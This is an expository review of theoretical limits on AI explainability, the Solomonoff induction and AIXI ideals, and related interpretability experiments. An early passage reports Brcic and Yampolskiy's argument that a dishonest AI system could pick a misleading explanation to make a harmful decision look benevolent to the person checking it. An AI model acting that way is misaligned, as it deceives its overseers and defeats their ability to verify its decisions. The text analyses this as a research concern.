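Yampolskiy's argument from compression also assumes that shortness makes an explanation comprehensible. The Go network is a counterexample. It is highly compressible, since its one megabyte of training code describes it completely, but nobody can learn from that code why the network chose one move over another.

A program can also be incompressible even though its answers are easy to explain. Suppose a program answers each of a million numbered questions by looking up a bit in a table that someone filled by tossing a coin. The table is almost certainly incompressible, but anyone can explain any of the program's answers by pointing to the entry.

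Yampolskiy quotes, in his own literature review, a 1998 warning from Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado that Kolmogorov complexity "measures the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them". They proposed a separate measure of how hard a string is to comprehend.

The same problem arises with a record of the whole computation behind a decision, which Brcic and Yampolskiy call the only perfectly correct explanation of it. For one move by the Go network, the record would contain at least tens of millions of multiplications. But a short program can generate it from the network and the board position, so the record's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than that of the network and position together. If low complexity made things comprehensible, the record would be about as easy to understand as the network.

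Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude instead that, because the full record is too long to read, a dishonest system could deceive the person checking it. Several simpler explanations will usually fit the same decision, and a person who sees only the decision and one explanation cannot tell whether that explanation is true. The system could therefore pick the explanation that makes a harmful decision look benevolent, and it would do this better the more it knew about the person. They offer only a proof sketch, but such deception seems a more pressing worry than incompressibility, because it arises even when short and accurate explanations exist.

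### When a complete explanation has to be long

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add a premise that Yampolskiy leaves out, namely that the task itself is complex. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. Let K(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that turns the input x into the output y, and let Q be the probability that the AI system responds to x with y. Their theorem is that, apart from a constant and a logarithmic term,

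length of the explanation in bits + log₂(1/Q) ≥ K(y | x).

The proof constructs a program from the explanation. The explanation is enough to calculate the probability of every output, and a standard code can then identify y with about log₂(1/Q) more bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that turns x into y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. If the right output is complex even given the input, and the system reliably produces it, then a complete explanation must be long.

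The theorem has no consequences for the loan example. A yes-or-no decision is a single bit, so K(y | x) is at most a small constant. More generally, K(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y, so the theorem never requires an explanation of the answer to a single question to be much longer than the answer.

The argument is stronger when we apply it to many questions at once. Suppose no program much shorter than a million bits can take a certain list of a million yes-or-no questions and produce the correct answers. We can treat the list as one long question, so if a system reliably gets all the answers right, no complete explanation of it is much shorter than a million bits. The sound part of the argument from incompressibility is that a system that knows a great many unrelated facts has no short complete description.

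Suzuki and Wang infer that such a system also has no interpretable complete explanation, because people can read only a limited amount. They estimate that someone reading day and night would read about four billion bits a year. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even when each parameter is rounded to four bits, so reading it would take seven years. They consider the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, and reply that a regular text has a short equivalent. But the table of coin tosses is irregular, and people can understand each entry without reading the rest, so length rules out comprehension only if the parts can't be understood separately.

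It is also uncertain how complex real tasks are in the required sense, and Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating this. They hypothesise that language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, because text generation worked poorly until large models arrived. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. This is sensible, and most existing methods already do it.

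### Rao's theorems on approximate explanations

An explanation that is slightly wrong may still be good enough, so a convincing impossibility result would have to show that simple explanations are badly wrong. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to measure how wrong they must be. Rao represents an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. "Simple enough" means that K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is below some threshold.

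The central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation g significantly simpler than the system f must differ from f on at least one input. This follows almost immediately from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g. The theorem does not establish how many inputs g gets wrong, or whether anyone would encounter them.

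Rao's calculation does show a large error for random functions, which assign a random yes or no to each string of n bits. Every explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for explanations of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits, which is too strong. For n = 20 there are about a million inputs, and a program of nearly a million bits can list almost all the correct outputs. But trained networks are not random functions, because random functions could not give good answers to questions that were absent from the training data.

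Another set of theorems concerns Lipschitz functions of d numbers between 0 and 1, meaning functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. Rao concludes that the complexity of explaining them grows exponentially with d, which would make systems with many inputs practically unexplainable. The theorem behind this conclusion gives only an upper bound. The bound comes from dividing the input space into a grid of small cells and storing one output value for each, which takes on the order of (L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ) bits if the permitted error is δ. An explanation of that length is sufficient, but a much shorter one may be too. For example, a constant function is Lipschitz, and a tiny program can compute it however large d is.

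Rao also states a lower bound of about L/2^(k/d) on the error of any k-bit explanation. The constant function refutes this too, since a tiny program computes it with no error. The proof treats L as the function's actual rate of change, but L is only the maximum rate. Even if the bound were correct, it would require only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d. With d = 100 and L/δ = 10, that is about 332 bits, whereas the upper bound is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

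Some smooth functions do need exponentially long explanations. One can build them by putting a small upward or downward bump in each cell of the grid. There are far more such functions than short programs, so most of them have no short approximation. But this is the counting argument again, and it doesn't show whether any trained network resembles these functions. As a reason for optimism, Rao also notes that if the data have a thousand dimensions but lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the upper bound is ten instead of a thousand.

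Local explanations only have to be accurate near one input. Rao's theorem is that their complexity grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes within it, because one constant value is then accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao uses a program that looks up the right value for each of many small regions, but does not count the bits needed to store those values. Where the proof works, the explanation amounts to telling a rejected applicant that the bank would refuse anyone with nearly the same data, which is short and accurate but gives no reason for the refusal.

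Rao's main conclusion for policy is that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. The proof depends on the error growing as systems become more complex than people can grasp. Rao cites an earlier theorem for this, but that theorem shows only that the worst error is at least the smallest possible change to a single output, not that the error grows with complexity.

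A simple explanation of a very complex system need not be wrong often. Imagine a classifier that follows a one-line rule except on one input in a billion, where it follows a random list of exceptions. Its complexity can be as high as we like, yet the one-line rule is right 99.9999999% of the time. Suzuki and Wang prove something similar for systems with random outputs. They take a simple distribution and slightly change the probabilities of two very complex outputs. The new distribution can be arbitrarily complex, but the simple one still approximates it almost perfectly. To establish the trilemma, Rao would have to show that advanced capabilities require complexity that affects ordinary inputs. This is plausible for systems that contain a great deal of knowledge, but it is a claim about useful tasks and does not follow from the theorems.

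Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction of this kind, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to remain accurate while being transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But users can interpret an output without having a simple function that matches the system on every input. Rao's practical proposals are better than the argument for them. Rao recommends that regulators state how much error they will tolerate in an explanation, demand more where the risks are higher, and tailor the requirements to the explanation's purpose.

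### How far researchers have simplified trained networks

Experiments can show how much of a real network people can understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

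The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the place where the string has to end. When the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks collapsed.

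Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. This error occurred in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts unexpected errors describes something real about the network, even if it isn't accurate on every input.

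A model can become easier to understand as its description gets longer. In one of their results, enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and made its circuits smaller, and so easier to understand. Listing the larger model's weights takes more bits, because each nonzero weight can be in more places.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely to reach the level of the most advanced systems. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also made it less capable. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Even so, the components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their account added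 another 1,217.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Explaining single weights does not explain how thousands of them work together on a difficult task. Gao and colleagues hope that automated tools will help with the very large circuits they expect in more capable models, but accept that such models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

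## Solomonoff induction and AIXI as uncomputable ideals

Solomonoff induction is the prediction method that led Ray Solomonoff to Kolmogorov complexity. It learns to predict any data that a program can generate. Marcus Hutter later extended it to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that also acts. Some researchers treat the two as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, but no program can compute either.

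### Solomonoff's mixture and its error bound

Bits arrive one at a time, and the task is to give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's method uses all the programs of a universal machine, including those that print forever, and gives a program p of l(p) bits the weight 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾. A ten-bit program thus counts 1,024 times as much as a twenty-bit one. M(x) is the combined weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x:

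M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

After seeing x, the method predicts a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). M(x) is also the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program is generated by coin tosses.

The true source of the data, μ, may be a fixed sequence or a random process, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between Solomonoff's probability and the true one, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most

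(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. An error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average there are fewer than 34,700 such errors, however long the sequence. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, quote the bound with an added constant, which the figure of 347 leaves out.

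The bound is easiest to see when μ is a fixed sequence with a 1,000-bit program. That program alone contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to M(x) for every opening stretch x of the sequence, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of only 1/2, M(x) halves, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

### Why no program can match it

Hilary Putnam published the decisive argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version in *Solomonoff Induction*.

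1. Take any program that reads the bits so far and calculates a probability for the next one.
2. Build a sequence by running this predictor at each step and choosing the bit that it thinks less likely, or 0 if there is a tie.
3. The sequence is computable, since a program for it needs only the predictor and an instruction to do the opposite.
4. The predictor gave the bit that actually came a probability of at most 1/2. It is therefore off by at least 1/2 at every step, which is a squared error of at least 1/4, and its total error grows without limit.

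If the program that generates this sequence has 1,000 bits, the total error of Solomonoff's method on the sequence is at most about 347. The predictor's total error exceeds 347 after about 1,400 steps. Solomonoff's method has a finite total error on every computable sequence, so it cannot itself be a program.

### AIXI

AIXI faces an unknown environment. At each step t it chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If its life ends at step m, it chooses

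aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is Solomonoff's mixture adapted to an agent. It equals Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ), where ν runs over all environments that a program can simulate and the weight w(ν) is larger for simpler ones. It gives the probability of the percepts if the agent takes the actions.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until step m in one possible future.
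- Each Σ adds up over the percepts that might come, because the agent doesn't control them.
- Each max picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then, and the arg max at the front returns the action to take now.

With only two actions and two percepts, looking 20 steps ahead means comparing about a trillion futures, and each requires a value of ξ that no program can compute exactly.

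According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Other agents may do better in a particular environment. The choice of universal machine matters more for AIXI than for prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights that makes the agent strongly believe that departing from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI may then never depart from the policy, and so never find out that the belief is false. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

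### Which versions can be approximated

A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be any use as a guide for practical research. None of the quantities below is computable, and their results on limit computability are mixed.

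| Quantity | Limit computable? |
|---|---|
| M(x), the weight of a string | Yes, with estimates that only rise |
| Solomonoff's prediction for the next bit | Yes, but the estimates can rise and fall |
| The mixture without programs whose output stops | No |
| AIXI with an infinite future and Hutter's original definition of value | No, even if nearly optimal actions are enough |
| Nearly optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime or a recursive definition of value | Yes |
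| Exactly optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime or a recursive definition of value | Not settled |

The negative results for AIXI and for the mixture in the third row hold for particular universal machines.

One can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once it has printed x, so the estimate never falls. A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall. AIXI has two further difficulties. First, choosing an exactly optimal action can require knowing whether two actions have exactly the same value, which may be impossible to determine by approximation. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best avoids this. Second, when the future is infinite, Hutter's original definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. A recursive definition, which adds the expected next reward to the value of what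 follows, removes that condition.

Limit computability is a weak form of approximation. Anyone who uses such a method eventually has to stop and act on the current estimate. As Sterkenburg observes, if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Computable versions

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, counting only programs that it has proved never overestimate. This excludes all longer or slower programs, as well as good programs that lack a short enough proof. Even so, each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. For l = 100 that is about 10³⁰ × t, which is too many to run in practice.

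Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, is a much looser approximation that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones, and it samples possible futures instead of going through them all. It learned simple games, including tic-tac-toe and a reduced version of Pac-Man, without being given the rules. But it could never learn the digits of π, which a short program can calculate, because the last few digits don't determine the next.

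Recent work trains neural networks to imitate universal prediction. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, then passed some of the output through more random networks. The resulting data contains patterns created by computation but is not about any particular subject. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, was trained only on this data and predicted the next character better than chance on all six test datasets. On some, it also beat a Markov model that predicts each character from at most the five before it. Larger transformers did better. After this training, fine-tuning on real data was faster and generalised better. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) instead builds a preference for simplicity into the transformer's training objective.

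Wan and Mei make the bolder claim that ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. A trained model can compress a text, and the better it predicts the text, the shorter the compressed version. But a program that prints the text this way must also contain the model's weights, which would make it enormous, so Wan and Mei build the weights into the universal machine. This can hide the 28 billion bits of a seven-billion-parameter model in the constant by which program lengths differ between universal machines. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method if one chooses a suitable universal machine. That a language model counts as one is therefore little evidence of how well it predicts.

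### Legg's theorems

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, asked how much a computable predictor could learn. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He gives the predictor unlimited computing time and data.

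For every n, some predictor only slightly longer than n bits learns all sequences of complexity up to n. It stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed a bit at that position. It then picks one whose output matches the data so far and predicts the bit that program printed next.

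Legg's first main theorem is that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. For example, if a predictor has complexity 500 and the instruction to do the opposite of what it predicts takes 100 bits, then the two together generate a sequence of complexity at most 600 that the predictor fails to learn.

Legg's second theorem is that for each formal theory there is a number m such that, for any n above m, the theory cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg adapts Chaitin's search program to look for a proof of such a statement and print the predictor. The predictor's complexity is then at most about 2 log₂ n plus a constant. But if the statement is true, the complexity is at least n minus a constant, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates that m would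 be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and machine. He states the theorem for consistent theories, but his proof also assumes that the statement found is true. Consistency is enough if the theory can prove his first theorem, because the theory could then derive a lower bound on K that Chaitin's theorem rules out.

Chaitin's theorem applies here because a predictor with the claimed power must be complex. Proving that a predictor has this power would therefore also prove that a specific string, the predictor's code, has high Kolmogorov complexity. Vassilev's and Hasan's arguments lack this step, since a prompt can be forbidden, or an output compliant, without being complex.

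But the theorem matters little for practical prediction, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. 2³⁰⁰ is already far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The simple predictor is too slow to use, but its guarantee can be proved because it doesn't imply that the predictor is complex.

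A limit on speed matters more. Legg notes that his argument still works when the measure of complexity includes computing time, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. Someone with a copy of a fast predictor can therefore produce a sequence that it always predicts wrongly, almost as fast as the predictor runs.

### Whether uncomputability rules out very capable AI

Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe and Everything* comes close to this inference. It describes Solomonoff's teenage hope for a method that would solve every scientific problem, and its introduction warns that a paradox "may keep such solutions out of reach". But the article also says that approximations are enough for most purposes. Legg concluded more narrowly that nobody can discover extremely powerful learning algorithms by mathematics alone, and that their development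 must become mainly experimental.

Uncomputability would rule out very capable AI only if such an AI had to predict every computable sequence. Human scientists don't meet that standard either. If a program could calculate a person's predictions, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence that the person fails to predict. Legg's result also shows that no finite level of complexity is beyond every program, since for every n some program learns to predict all sequences of complexity up to n.

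In practice, too, AI systems have solved hard problems without being universal predictors. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, mention systems that have constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They think the theory gives some reason to expect that current methods could reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", though they call their arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Their caution is warranted, because a guarantee that holds with unlimited computing power doesn't show what a feasible amount will achieve.

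### Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide practice

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction, which real systems could approach. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines without explaining how to build one. They also take from AIXI theory a rough recipe for a general agent, which is to train a broad predictor and add planning.

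Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual defence of Solomonoff's method is inconsistent. Critics object that the method's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. After a long run of zeros, it may predict another zero on an ordinary machine but a one on a contrived machine for which "zeros, then ones" is the simpler pattern. Defenders reply that the predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that the method is uncomputable, and defenders reply that computable approximations can be used instead. But Neth argues that these approximations need not converge, so anyone who relies on them can't use convergence to answer the first objection.

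The proof uses Putnam's argument. Every computable predictor gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and different predictors may exclude different sequences. Neth illustrates this with one predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another that gives probability 1 to an endless sequence of zeros. However many zeros appear, the first gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1, so their predictions never converge. Accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would mean assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

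A referee objected that someone could hold Solomonoff's probabilities as their real beliefs and use approximations only to calculate them. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a person or a machine can hold beliefs that no program can compute. Sterkenburg accepts that approximations need not agree. He adds that any computable approximation loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable data, and that the theory gives no way to tell which approximation will do better in the short run. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

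Neth and Sterkenburg are right that the full guarantee does not hold under approximation, but a restricted one does. Bloem shows that a mixture over a limited class of programs keeps a bounded total error on data from that class. The class can be as broad as all programs that run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the programs in the class always finish, a computer can approximate the mixture to any desired precision. Two mixtures that give weight to every program in the same class will almost surely converge on data from that class. These guarantees require the assumption that the data come from the class. This defeats the hope for a method free of assumptions, but an engineer has to make some assumption anyway. Engineers can use the theory to choose a broad one, but they need experiments to find out whether it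 helps. Bloem's transformer still performs worse than the simple Markov model on some of the test datasets.
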